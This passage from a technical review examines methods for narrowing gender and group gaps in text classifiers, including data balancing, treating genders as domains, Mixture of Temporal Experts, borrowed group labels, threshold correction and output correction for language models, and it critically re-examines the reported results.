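| Group A | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Group B | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Group A gets more votes for a hidden reason, such as posting in a part of the website where readers are more generous. Half of each group's reviews are informative, so penalizing the classifier for predicting differently for A and B would not stop it from using informativeness.

Joint balancing gives every combination of group and label a total weight of 100. This reduces the weight of A's helpful reviews, which are mostly informative, and increases the weight of its unhelpful ones, which are mostly vague. Informative reviews then make up 42% of A's total weight and 58% of B's. Balancing has created a correlation between group and informativeness, so the same penalty would now reduce the classifier's reliance on informativeness, its best predictor.

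Balancing also doesn't guarantee equal errors in this example. A classifier that relies only on informativeness finds 90 of A's 130 helpful reviews (69%) and 60 of B's 70 (86%), whatever weights the reviews have in training.

Schrouff and colleagues found the problem in the Amazon data. When they trained on the original data with a medium or strong penalty, accuracy hardly depended on the correlation in the test data. On the balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy depend more on the correlation, and accuracy was lower than with the same penalty on the original data.

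For the other graphs, the penalty compared predictions within each label. In the simple case, it made little difference after balancing. In the entangled case, it greatly improved accuracy for the worst group, but with a third factor it reduced that group's accuracy to chance, probably because the classifier came to rely on the green cross alone.

### Similarity to the majority

A classifier may do well on a small group without many examples if that group resembles the majority. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, using hospital discharge summaries to predict which of the 100 most common diagnosis codes applied to each patient.

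The researchers calculated how often each code occurred in each group of patients, then measured how far these frequencies were from those in the whole test set. They used cosine distance, which is zero when the proportions are the same. For Clinical Longformer, the best of their three models, groups at a greater distance tended to have a lower macro-F1 (correlation −0.973). The correlation between a group's macro-F1 and its share of the data was only 0.371, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.158).

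The contrast is less clear than it looks. Patients aged 18 to 29 had a distance of 0.357 from the overall pattern, while no other group exceeded 0.095, and they had by far the lowest macro-F1. Excluding them weakens the correlation between distance and performance to −0.77, and excluding patients over 90 as well weakens it to −0.62. The 16 data points also overlap, because each patient counts towards a gender, an age group, an ethnic group and an insurance type, and one point is the entire test set. With so few points, the data are compatible with even a 0.6 correlation between a group's share and its performance.

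Across ten non-overlapping groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, distance and share correlated with macro-F1 about equally strongly (−0.606 and 0.557), and neither correlation was significant. Across 15 groups defined by insurance and ethnicity, distance had the stronger correlation (−0.705, compared with 0.372 for share).

Jones and colleagues also point to patients over 90, who made up only 3.33% of the data but had the highest precision, recall and micro-F1. They suggest that these patients' diagnoses resemble those of patients aged 70 to 89. But with Clinical Longformer, the over-90s had a lower macro-F1 than the overall figure (57.4 compared with 60.5) and a slightly lower AUC. They were also about as far from the overall pattern as patients aged 30 to 49, whose micro-F1 was almost eight points lower. Some of the over-90s' high scores may reflect more diagnoses per patient, since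 precision rises with the base rate.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect larger errors for groups far from the overall average. When a number is predicted from an imprecise measurement, the best single rule for everyone pulls predictions towards that average. For example, if two groups have average true scores of 1 and 4, and the second is twice as large, the overall average is 3. If predictions move a third of the way towards 3, they average 1.67 for the first group, which is 0.67 too high, and 3.67 for the second, which is 0.33 too low.

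With equal numbers from each group, the overall average would be 2.5. If predictions were pulled toward that average as strongly as before, they would be 0.5 too high for the first group and 0.5 too low for the second. Balancing makes the errors equal in size, but the classifier still overrates one group and underrates the other.

A group's distance from the overall average is hard to separate from its size. A large group lies close to the average partly because it makes up so much of it, and adding texts from a small group moves the average towards that group. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that similarity matters. However, they measured group shares in the test data and never changed the balance of the training data, so their results can't show how much balancing would help a group that is both small and unusual.

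### The case for balancing

Supporters of balancing can reply that it often does as well as more complicated methods and costs less. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with methods including Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. They used two image datasets and two text datasets, and treated each combination of label and attribute as a group. The scores are the accuracy for the worst group:

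| Training | Civil Comments | MultiNLI | Average of all four datasets | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 39 |
| Groups downsampled to equal size | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 5 |
| Groups sampled equally often | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 33 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 39 |

On Civil Comments, a toxic comment detection dataset, both kinds of balancing did slightly better than Group DRO. Downsampling was also about seven times faster than Group DRO, and it kept its accuracy during long training, while the other methods tended to get worse. The attribute was whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities, such as female or Muslim, so the result doesn't concern the author's gender.

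MultiNLI was the exception. Its task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" make a contradiction more likely. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much data to remove a correlation that affects so few examples. They conclude that simple balancing may work only when the misleading correlation covers most of the data.

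Downsampling and Group DRO also needed group labels to choose the best settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered the worst group's accuracy by 10.4 points with downsampling and 14.9 points with Group DRO.

When balancing fails, developers can also plot a learning curve for each group to see whether more data from the smaller group would still reduce the gap. Schrouff and colleagues demonstrate further checks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using a classifier that recognises blond hair and comparing its errors across perceived gender. Balancing reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.243 to 0.125 and raised the worst group's accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, but a clear difference between groups remained.

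Schrouff and colleagues first tried a network already trained on a large collection of other images, in case the original one had learned poor representations. This improved accuracy but hardly changed the gap, which was now 0.111. They then trained on the original data with a penalty for predicting differently across groups with the same label. If the signals had been entangled, this should have helped the worst group. Instead, that group's accuracy dropped to 0.146, and the gap fell to 0.001 because the classifier did badly in both groups. They take this as a sign of a third factor and suggest balancing on other recorded attributes too. The diagnosis is tentative, because they had to assume that the label causes the image and could not identify the factor.

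## Methods that adapt a classifier, and what they do to gender gaps

If a gender gap remains after balancing the data, developers can change how the classifier learns. Researchers developed one such method, domain adaptation, mainly to keep classifiers accurate on new kinds of text, so an adapted classifier may become more accurate without treating women and men more equally. Huang uses it to reduce the gender gap directly, while Liu and colleagues use it to counter the loss of accuracy over time and then check the gap.

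### Women's and men's texts as two domains

Huang's method builds on a 2007 technique by Hal Daumé III called "frustratingly easy domain adaptation". It gives the classifier three copies of every feature: a general copy for all texts, one only for women's texts and one only for men's. If x stands for the features of a text and 0 for an equally long row of zeros, the classifier receives:

training text by a woman: (x, x, 0)

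training text by a man: (x, 0, x)

any text at test time: (x, 0, 0)

With a vocabulary of "great", "slow" and "refund", a review that contains "great" and "refund" has x = (1, 0, 1). The training input is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) if a woman wrote the review and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) if a man did. For neural classifiers, x is the encoder's output. At test time the classifier uses only the general copy, so unlike Han and colleagues' gated model, it doesn't need the author's gender.

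One reason to expect smaller gaps is that the classifier has less need to infer gender from words during training. Suppose women use the word "lovely" more than men, but equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, and also leave more favourable reviews. An ordinary classifier can gain accuracy by treating "lovely" as a sign of a favourable review, because it suggests a female author. With the extra copies, the training input already reveals the author's gender, so the general copy of "lovely" is no longer useful as a clue to gender.

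The general copy also depends less on which gender wrote more texts. Say the best weight for a word is a in women's texts and b in men's. The general and female weights must then add up to a, and the general and male weights to b. Logistic regression normally penalises the sum of the squared weights, and this sum is smallest when

general weight = (a + b) / 3

The formula doesn't depend on the number of texts from each gender, whereas a single shared weight would lie closer to the best weight for the larger group. This calculation assumes that the classifier can reach a and b exactly, but it suggests that the method has some of the effect of balancing the data.

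It also shows that the method underweights words that mean the same for everyone (a = b). Their general weight is only two thirds of a, and the gender-specific copy that supplied the rest in training is missing at test time. This underweighting can favour the more common label.

### Comparison with masking, weighting and adversarial training

Huang applied the method to logistic regression, a recurrent neural network (RNN) and BERT, and compared it with three other ways of reducing bias:

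- Masking hides gendered words. Huang translated an English word list into the other languages with a multilingual dictionary.
- Instance weighting changes how much each training text counts, based on how its gendered words relate to its label.
- Adversarial training rewards the encoder when a second classifier fails to guess the author's gender.

The table averages the published scores over the four languages in each collection. Lower "Fair" scores are better.

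| Classifier | Reviews, macro-F1 | Reviews, "Fair" | Hate speech, macro-F1 | Hate speech, "Fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.7 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 16.8 |
| with masking | 87.2 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 15.4 |
| with gender domains | 86.3 | 3.0 | 70.7 | 13.1 |
| RNN | 83.7 | 3.4 | 67.6 | 26.6 |
| with masking | 84.8 | 3.8 | 66.6 | 15.7 |
| with instance weighting | 85.1 | 3.1 | 66.4 | 17.5 |
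| with adversarial training | 86.4 | 3.8 | 66.3 | 15.3 |
| with gender domains | 85.7 | 2.6 | 70.1 | 16.2 |
| BERT | 92.5 | 4.2 | 69.4 | 13.3 |
| with masking | 91.9 | 3.4 | 69.8 | 17.1 |
| with gender domains | 92.6 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 8.4 |

Treating gender as a domain improved the "Fair" score (lower is better) of all three classifiers on all eight datasets. Averaged over the classifiers, the score fell by 14% to 58%, depending on the dataset. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, since the classifiers share test sets, but if the method had no effect, a given classifier would have only about a 1 in 256 chance of improving on all eight datasets. Macro-F1 changed by about 1% or less on the reviews and the English tweets, and rose by 7% to 11% on the three smaller hate-speech datasets.

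Huang's advantage over the other debiasing methods is smaller. On average, those methods had a better "Fair" score than Huang's on two datasets: Danish reviews (1.9 compared with 2.3) and Spanish hate speech (16.1 compared with 17.1). These averages mix classifiers, because three of the five alternatives use an RNN and only one uses BERT.

Among classifiers of the same type, gender domains did better than masking in 19 of 24 cases, including all eight with BERT. Among the RNNs, however, instance weighting was fairer than gender domains on six of the eight datasets, and adversarial training was fairer on four and tied on one.

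Some of these fairer alternatives classified poorly. On Spanish tweets, instance weighting and adversarial training roughly halved the RNN's "Fair" score (lower is fairer), but its macro-F1 fell from 65.3 to about 54. On English reviews, instance weighting had a better "Fair" score than gender domains (2.8 compared with 4.1), and its macro-F1 was only 1.3 points lower.

Masking and instance weighting both rely on gendered words, which mostly refer to the people a text mentions. The measured gap is between female and male authors, so the methods' uneven effects are unsurprising.

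The size of the improvements on tweets is uncertain. Most of the RNN's average gain comes from Portuguese, where the "Fair" score fell from 44.1 to 11.7 on a test set with only about 41 hateful tweets. The experiments also lacked a control that assigned authors to two domains at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from separating women and men, and how much from adding features in training and dropping them afterwards.

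### How the Mixture of Temporal Experts works

Liu and colleagues' Mixture of Temporal Experts (MoTE) starts with a classifier trained on older texts and keeps its encoder fixed. The encoder's output for text i is zᵢ.

The method first sorts the source texts into T clusters, where T is the number of time periods, using the K-means algorithm. K-means starts with T centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps. The difference between a text and the centre cⱼ of cluster j is its shift vector:

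vᵢⱼ = zᵢ − cⱼ

Each cluster has an "expert", a small neural network with its own classification layer. A router decides which experts process a text:

G(z) = TopK(softmax(W × z), K)

W contains the router's adjustable weights. The softmax function turns the router's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. TopK then keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Liu and colleagues set K to 2. If softmax gives four experts 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, then G is (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), and only the first two experts process the text.

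Each selected expert adds the text's shift vector to its own output before predicting a probability pⱼ for every label. The combined score for a label is

p = (1/K) × Σ Gⱼ × pⱼ

If one expert gives a review a 60% probability of having five stars and the other gives it 20%, the score for five stars is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.18. The five ratings' scores add up to 0.4 instead of 1, but this doesn't change which rating has the highest score.

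During a warm-up, the router learns to send each source text to the expert for its cluster. The router and experts then train together, with a small penalty if the router keeps using the same few experts. The method needs no labels for the new texts.

The clusters depend on the encoder's output, not on dates, so an expert need not correspond to a period, despite the name. Because the encoder has already learned to predict ratings, the clusters might separate satisfied from dissatisfied customers as much as old reviews from new ones.

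The shift vector, zᵢ − cⱼ, isn't specific to time either. Each expert's cⱼ is the same for every text, so if the classification layer is linear, as is usual, it can absorb this constant. Adding zᵢ − cⱼ then has the same effect as adding the encoder's original output zᵢ, and any benefit may come from giving the classification layer direct access to that output.

### Results on newer reviews

Liu and colleagues compared MoTE with the unadapted classifier and three other methods. ChronosLex trains on one period after another in chronological order. Self-labelling lets the old classifier label the new texts, then trains a new classifier on both old and new texts. Anti-CF adds small adjustable modules to the old classifier and uses its original predictions to restrain the changes. The table gives macro-F1, with the "Fair" score in brackets:

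| Method | English | French | German | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 48.9 (2.21) | 35.1 (2.00) | 34.0 (2.15) | 49.8 (2.13) |
| ChronosLex | 48.0 (2.23) | 41.5 (2.04) | 38.5 (2.17) | 47.6 (2.16) |
| Self-labelling | 40.5 (2.13) | 38.1 (1.97) | 28.3 (2.08) | 46.5 (2.03) |
| Anti-CF | 25.3 (2.14) | 15.6 (1.80) | 16.8 (1.99) | 32.8 (2.11) |
| MoTE | 53.3 (2.17) | 45.0 (1.97) | 46.7 (2.14) | 52.8 (2.06) |
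| MoTE without router | 40.7 (2.18) | 40.2 (1.96) | 42.5 (2.16) | 49.9 (2.10) |
| MoTE without shift vectors | 47.6 (2.18) | 34.8 (1.97) | 44.8 (2.14) | 48.8 (2.06) |

MoTE had the highest macro-F1 in every language, between 2.9 and 12.7 points above the unadapted classifier. Some of this gain may come from training data, since MoTE used all the source data and the unadapted classifier used only one period. When both were trained only on the first period, MoTE's advantage shrank to 0.7 points in English, 7.2 in French, 6.6 in German and 0.8 in Danish.

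Liu and colleagues ran ablations that removed one component at a time. Without the router, each text went to a single random expert, and macro-F1 fell by 2.8 to 12.6 points. Removing the shift vectors lowered macro-F1 by 1.9 to 10.1 points and left the method slightly worse than the unadapted classifier in every language except German. Skipping the warm-up had a smaller effect. These ablations don't show that the method tracks time, because the researchers didn't test a version with clusters based on dates or one that passes the encoder's output directly to the experts.

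MoTE was also tested on European Union legal documents in 23 languages, with training documents from 1958 to 2010 and test documents from 2012 to 2016. Its macro-F1 was 6.8 to 20.8 points higher than ChronosLex's. The documents have no gender labels, so this experiment gives no evidence about fairness.

On the reviews, MoTE improved the "Fair" score by 0.01 to 0.07. Liu and colleagues conclude that it improves fairness, but they don't report how much the score varies between runs, and differences this small could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that MoTE made the classifier much more accurate without noticeably widening the gender gap.

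### Why relying on the old predictions can look fair

Anti-CF had a better "Fair" score than the unadapted classifier in all four languages, but its macro-F1 was 17 to 24 points lower. Self-labelling also had a better "Fair" score in all four, but its macro-F1 was lower in three.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods amplify the old classifier's mistakes. If the old classifier gives many two-star reviews one star, self-labelling trains the new classifier on those errors as if they were correct. Rare ratings are affected most, and macro-F1 weights them as heavily as common ones. The researchers add that the loss was larger where the old classifier was weak, as in French and German. Their scores don't support this, because both methods lost the most in English and self-labelling gained three points in French.

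The better "Fair" scores may be another case of what Lin and colleagues call "false fairness", in which a classifier predicts some ratings so rarely that it can't treat women and men very differently on them.

Anti-CF seems to have come close to giving every French review the same rating. A classifier that did so would have a macro-F1 of 15.6 if 64% of the reviews had that rating, but its "Fair" score would be exactly zero, and Anti-CF's was 1.80. All the "Fair" scores in the table lie between 1.80 and 2.23, even though macro-F1 ranges from 15.6 to 53.3. The score apparently changes little even when a classifier's behaviour changes a lot, which is another reason not to read much into differences of a few hundredths.

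### Borrowing group labels from another task

The methods above were tested on data with gender labels. Many collections have none, but a related collection may. Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, train one encoder on two tasks at once. Task A is the one they want to make fairer, and only task B has group labels. Each task has its own classification layer, and the total loss is

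loss on A + loss on B + λ × ε(B)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to fairness, and ε(B) measures unfairness on task B. Training changes the shared encoder to reduce ε(B), and this change may also make task A fairer.

For each true label and each prediction, ε compares two groups by the ratio of how often the classifier makes that prediction. It is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. In the invented hate-speech example, the classifier wrongly flags 10% of women's harmless tweets and 15% of men's. This ratio, 1.5, is the largest, so ε is 0.41. An ε of zero would mean exact equalized odds. Because it uses ratios, ε is very sensitive to rare errors. False positive rates of 1% and 2% would give 0.69, although they differ by only one percentage point.

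Aguirre and Dredze tried this on three pairs of tasks, using hospital notes, Trustpilot reviews, and social media posts. The table shows ε for the target task:

| Target task | Groups | Ordinary training | Fairness loss with the task's own labels | Second task, no fairness loss | Second task with fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Gender | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Medical conditions | Gender | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
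| Review sentiment | Gender and age | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Review topic | Gender and age | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 0.86 |
| Tweet sentiment | Dialect | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Toxic posts | Race of the people targeted | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.45 | 0.80 |

Borrowed labels made the classifier fairer than ordinary training did on all six tasks, and they worked better than the task's own labels on five. F1 fell by less than a point on five tasks and rose by 1.9 points on predicting deaths, but for that task, adding the second task without any fairness loss worked slightly better.

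The method can also combine attributes labelled in separate tasks. When one review task had only gender labels and the other only age labels, ε across the four combinations of gender and age fell to 0.58 for sentiment and 0.82 for topic.

It's less clear that knowledge about particular groups passes from one task to the other. For tweet sentiment, Aguirre and Dredze also borrowed labels from unrelated tasks. A fairness loss for gender and age in reviews reduced the gap between dialects in tweets from 0.33 to 0.23, more than a fairness loss for race in toxic posts did. Reviews labelled by gender and age contain no direct information about dialect, so the fairness loss may instead make the encoder rely less on superficial cues in general. Aguirre and Dredze consider this part of the explanation. They also found that the benefit disappeared when they trained on the two tasks one after the other.

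Their model selection favours the fairness methods. For these methods, they chose the classifier with the lowest ε on development data among those with at least 95% of the ordinary classifier's F1 score, but they chose the ordinary classifier by F1 alone. Picking the fairest of many training runs would lower ε somewhat even if the fairness loss had no effect. This selection also required group labels for the target task, which the method is supposed to do without.

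### Predicting gender with a model trained elsewhere

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a model to predict gender, which they call the "demonic" model, on a collection with gender labels. They then freeze and transfer this model, and train the main classifier so that its internal representation of a text is as independent as possible of the gender model's. Later predictions use only the main classifier.

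To measure dependence between the two representations of each text, the method pairs them, then shuffles the pairs so that each representation is matched with one from a random text. If the two representations are independent, the real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the real pairs would have to move, on average, to match the shuffled ones.

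Labels give the simplest example. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 tweets in the earlier example, where men wrote 80% of the positive ones. Of the real pairs of gender and prediction, 40% are then men with positive predictions, 40% are women with negative predictions, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Shuffled pairs have 25% in each combination, so 30% of the real pairs must move to match the shuffled ones.

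Counted in this way, Leteno and colleagues' bound is

dependence on true gender ≤ dependence on predicted gender + 2 × error rate of the gender model

A gender model that is wrong 2% of the time weakens the guarantee by four points. One that is wrong 25% of the time makes the guarantee worthless, because dependence can never exceed 50% when the two groups are equally large. If the gender model comes from another dataset, its error rate on that dataset understates its error on the classifier's data. The bound then needs extra terms for how much the two datasets differ and for how well any single model could do on both.

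Leteno and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, using different sources for the gender model:

| Source of the gender model | Gender accuracy on Bios | Occupation accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| 1% of the Bios training set | 99.0% | 82.4% | 11.0 |
| 8,640 artificial sentences | 98.1% | 82.2% | 11.1 |
| 2,700 generated descriptions of people | 98.4% | 82.4% | 11.1 |
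| Descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 82.5% | 13.2 |
| Same, with weak domain adaptation | 96.5% | 82.5% | 12.6 |
| Same, with medium domain adaptation | 98.0% | 82.4% | 11.3 |
| Same, with strong domain adaptation | 95.9% | 82.5% | 12.8 |

The artificial sentences and generated descriptions worked almost as well as biographies from Bios. To make the transfer harder, Leteno and colleagues removed gendered words from the descriptions. The gender model's accuracy then averaged 75.3% and varied widely between runs. Domain adaptation, which trained the model to represent the descriptions and biographies similarly, restored most of its accuracy.

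The gap between women and men (GAP) didn't closely follow the gender model's accuracy. GAP fell by 0.6 points when that accuracy rose from 75.3% to 96.5%, and by another 1.3 points when accuracy rose to 98.0%. The strength of the adaptation needs careful tuning, and the best setting would be hard to identify without gender labels for the target data.

Bios is also an easy case because the biographies contain pronouns, which usually indicate gender. On tweets, Elazar and Goldberg's gender classifier was wrong 32% of the time, too often for the bound to guarantee anything. The method might still help with tweets or reviews, but these experiments don't test that.

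Predictions became fairer even though gender was still easy to detect in the main classifier's internal representation. A separate classifier could identify gender from that representation 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% after ordinary training. When Leteno and colleagues gave independence 100 times as much weight, that rate fell to 77.7%, but GAP rose from 11.0 to 12.1 and accuracy dropped by 1.2 points.

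Real gender labels are still useful where they exist. With a newer encoder based on the Mistral language model, the GAP was 13.9 with ordinary training and 10.0 with the independence method. Han and colleagues' gated model, trained on data balanced within each occupation, lowered it to 7.3, but was 0.8 points less accurate than the independence method.

Neither this method nor the one by Aguirre and Dredze has been tested on newer texts or across languages. Such tests matter because the group-robust methods in *FairLex* often failed to help the weakest groups in newer court cases.

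### Moving thresholds when base rates change

Post-processing changes how a classifier's outputs become decisions without changing the classifier itself. Asiaee and Aryan use it to restore demographic parity when base rates have changed and the new data are unlabelled.

Their method first corrects the predicted probabilities in each group:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the target base rate) / (odds of the source base rate)

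If a group's base rate has risen from 30% to 50%, its odds have risen from 0.43 to 1, so the factor is 1 / 0.43, or 2.33. A text with a predicted probability of 40% has odds of 0.67. Multiplying these by 2.33 gives odds of 1.56, or a probability of 61%.

The method needs an estimate of the target base rate. One option is to start with the source base rate, correct all the probabilities, take their average as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. The method then tries different shares of positive predictions. For each share, it finds the threshold for each group that produces that share, and it keeps the share with the lowest estimated error.

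The correction has a limited effect because it never changes the order of texts within a group. For a given share of positive predictions, the classifier selects the same texts with or without it, so the correction can only help choose the share. In the simulation with swapped base rates, setting thresholds without the correction left a parity gap of 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the full method.

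On a version of the Adult income data with altered base rates, narrowing the gap reduced accuracy more when the groups' base rates were further apart. With target base rates of 15% and 40%, the gap fell from 18.9 points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With base rates of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 0.4, and accuracy fell by only half a point.

There are no results on text, where the method is hard to use. It requires the group of every new case, which for tweets or reviews means the author's gender. It also assumes that only the base rate changes within each group, so it does not allow for new vocabulary.

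### Correcting the answers of a language model

Users of a commercial language model often can't retrain it, but they may be able to see the probabilities of its answers. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 S whether comments from Civil Comments were toxic and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They also trained a logistic regression on the model's internal representations.

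Both classifiers flagged harmless comments about Muslims and Jewish people more often than harmless comments about Christians. For comments about Muslims, the false positive rate was 1.89 times the rate for Christians when the model answered directly and 2.24 times with the logistic regression. For comments about Jewish people, the ratios were 1.48 and 1.71. As in other work on Civil Comments, the groups are the people mentioned in the comments, not their authors.

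The researchers first added a request to the prompt, such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision", and also tried versions that named religion in general or the specific group. With these prompts, the false positive rates for the two groups were still about 40% higher than for comments about Christians. This is understandable because the model classifies one comment at a time, while a gap in error rates exists only across many comments.

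A small correction model worked better. It takes the comment as input and produces probabilities, which are multiplied by the language model's. If the language model gives a harmless comment a 60% probability of being toxic, the odds are 1.5. A correction with odds of 0.5 reduces them to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and the comment is no longer flagged. The correction model is trained to make the scores of harmless comments similar across groups while changing the original predictions as little as possible. It needs group labels only during training.

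This reduced the disparity without a severe loss of performance. When Atwood and colleagues could train a classifier on the internal representations, adding a fairness penalty during training generally worked better than correcting the outputs later. But the correction model can be reused. One trained for PaLM 2 S also made the larger PaLM 2 L fairer, although performance fell more than it had with PaLM 2 S. A website whose provider replaces the language model might therefore be able to keep its correction model, but it would have to measure the gaps again.

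In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) use separate prompts to get the label and the group from the language model. For Bias in Bios, these are a person's occupation and sex. They combine the probabilities of the answers into 56 numbers, one for each pair of occupation and sex. They then train a small classifier on these numbers and labelled examples to predict occupation under a fairness constraint. Once trained, the classifier no longer needs data on anyone's sex because it uses the language model's estimate.

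The most accurate classifier in these experiments had an equalized-odds gap of 49 points on Bios, which leaves much room for improvement. For at least one occupation, the share of people given a particular prediction differed by that much between women and men. The constraint generally gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than replacing some of the classifier's predictions with the most common label. This was true for GPT-4o, which users can access only through its outputs, and for three models with downloadable weights.

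For the downloadable models, the answer probabilities generally worked better than the thousands of numbers in the internal representations. The researchers attribute this largely to the small training sets (20,000 biographies for Bios). When they varied the amount of training data on Adult, the internal representations did better once there were enough examples.

On Bios, the final classifier was no worse when the model wasn't asked to guess a person's sex. The 28 occupation probabilities alone predicted sex with 87.7% accuracy (averaged over the two sexes), compared with 99.6% when the model's guess was included. Leaving out the question usually made the classifier worse on the two income datasets, where there are only two labels and their probabilities are less informative about the group.

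## Whether adaptation helps fairness more where the data are gender-balanced

Balancing the data and adapting the classifier might work better together than separately. When Liu and colleagues tested their adaptation method, MoTE, on Trustpilot data, it improved the "Fair" score most in Danish, the language with the most even mix of women and men. They suggest that MoTE improves fairness more in gender-balanced data, perhaps because such data contain more texts from the minority group for it to learn from.

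### The Danish result

Lower "Fair" scores are better, so an improvement is a fall in the score:

| Language | Men per woman | Women's share | "Fair", unadapted | "Fair", MoTE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.51 | 39.8% | 2.21 | 2.17 | 0.04 (1.8%) |
| French | 1.29 | 43.7% | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 (1.5%) |
| German | 1.29 | 43.7% | 2.15 | 2.14 | 0.01 (0.5%) |
| Danish | 1.14 | 46.7% | 2.13 | 2.06 | 0.07 (3.3%) |

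Danish is the most balanced of the four languages and has the largest improvement, which fits the claim, but English is the least balanced and has the second-largest. The correlation between the gender ratio and the percentage improvement is −0.41 with all four languages and +0.68 without Danish. The positive correlation would mean that fairness improves more where the data are less balanced. If balance had no effect, the most balanced language would still have the largest improvement one time in four by chance.

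The improvements are also very small. The paper doesn't give the unit of its "Fair" scores, even in its appendix, but they are probably percentages, like the F1 and AUC scores in the same table. That would make the Danish improvement 0.07 percentage points. With two genders, "Fair" is the sum of two gaps, so it couldn't exceed 2 if the gaps were written as fractions, yet most of the scores do. Adding up the gaps for all five ratings would allow higher values, but the ten gaps would then have to average about 21 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

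Chance could easily produce a change of that size. If the Danish test set is a fifth of the corpus, it has about 93,000 reviews. If the adapted classifier is right where the unadapted one is wrong, or the reverse, on only 2% of those reviews, the standard error of the change in the gap between women's and men's error rates is 0.09 points, which is more than the reported improvement. For the other three languages, which have far fewer reviews, it is 0.3 to 0.4 points.

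One can also check whether Danish improves most with the other adaptation methods in the same paper, or when MoTE trains only on the first period. These are the percentage improvements over the unadapted classifier, with negative numbers where the score got worse:

| Method | English | French | German | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoTE | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| MoTE, trained on the first period only | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
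| Self-labelling | 3.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Anti-CF | 3.2 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| ChronosLex | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

Danish comes first in three of the five rows and last in one. The exception, Anti-CF, is weak evidence against the claim because that method classified poorly. The second row supports the claim but isn't independent of the first, since both use Danish reviews from the same final period. Danish may well be unusual, but these experiments can't show which of its properties is responsible.

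### A larger share of women or a larger corpus

The Danish corpus has 467,215 reviews, more than ten times as many as any other corpus. Women wrote about 218,000 of them, compared with about 17,500 in English, 11,700 in German and 10,700 in French. If the Danish corpus were as unbalanced as the English one, it would still have about 186,000 reviews by women. The Danish corpus does offer more data from the minority group, as Liu and colleagues propose, but almost entirely because it is larger.

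Danish also has the most even mix of ratings. Its most common rating is 26 times as frequent as its rarest, compared with 43 times in German, where fairness improved least. Across the four languages, the percentage improvement has a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of reviews, −0.84 with the imbalance between ratings, and −0.41 with the gender ratio. The gender ratio has the weakest correlation, but four languages are too few to tell which of the three explains the improvement.

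It is also unclear how gender balance would help MoTE in particular. The method never receives the author's gender, so more reviews by women could help it only indirectly, by giving its experts more examples of how women write.

Gender balance could more directly help a method that uses gender during training. Lin and colleagues' method pulls the encoder's outputs for two texts closer together if the texts have the same label but were written by people of different genders. It needs such mixed pairs within each small batch of training texts. About 50% of the pairs with a given label are mixed if women wrote half of the texts with that label, and 43% if they wrote 31%, as in the Italian hate-speech data. The Italian data therefore provide only about a seventh fewer useful pairs than balanced data would, and the loss would become severe only in a much more uneven corpus.

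### The same question in eight corpora

Huang's experiments allow a better test because they cover eight corpora and three classifiers. His method also uses gender, by treating women's and men's texts as two domains. The table gives the "Fair" score before and after adaptation, with the percentage improvement in brackets:

| Corpus | Women's share | Logistic regression | RNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
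| English reviews | 39.8% | 4.2 → 2.8 (33%) | 5.2 → 4.1 (21%) | 4.9 → 3.3 (33%) |
| French reviews | 42.9% | 7.7 → 1.7 (78%) | 1.5 → 0.9 (40%) | 4.6 → 3.4 (26%) |
| German reviews | 43.0% | 7.6 → 4.3 (43%) | 3.7 → 3.5 (5%) | 3.5 → 2.7 (23%) |
| Danish reviews | 47.5% | 6.2 → 3.3 (47%) | 3.1 → 1.9 (39%) | 3.9 → 1.7 (56%) |
| English tweets | 49.8% | 6.2 → 4.3 (31%) | 5.4 → 4.7 (13%) | 4.9 → 2.2 (55%) |
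| Spanish tweets | 45.5% | 27.2 → 18.5 (32%) | 25.9 → 22.8 (12%) | 15.6 → 10.1 (35%) |
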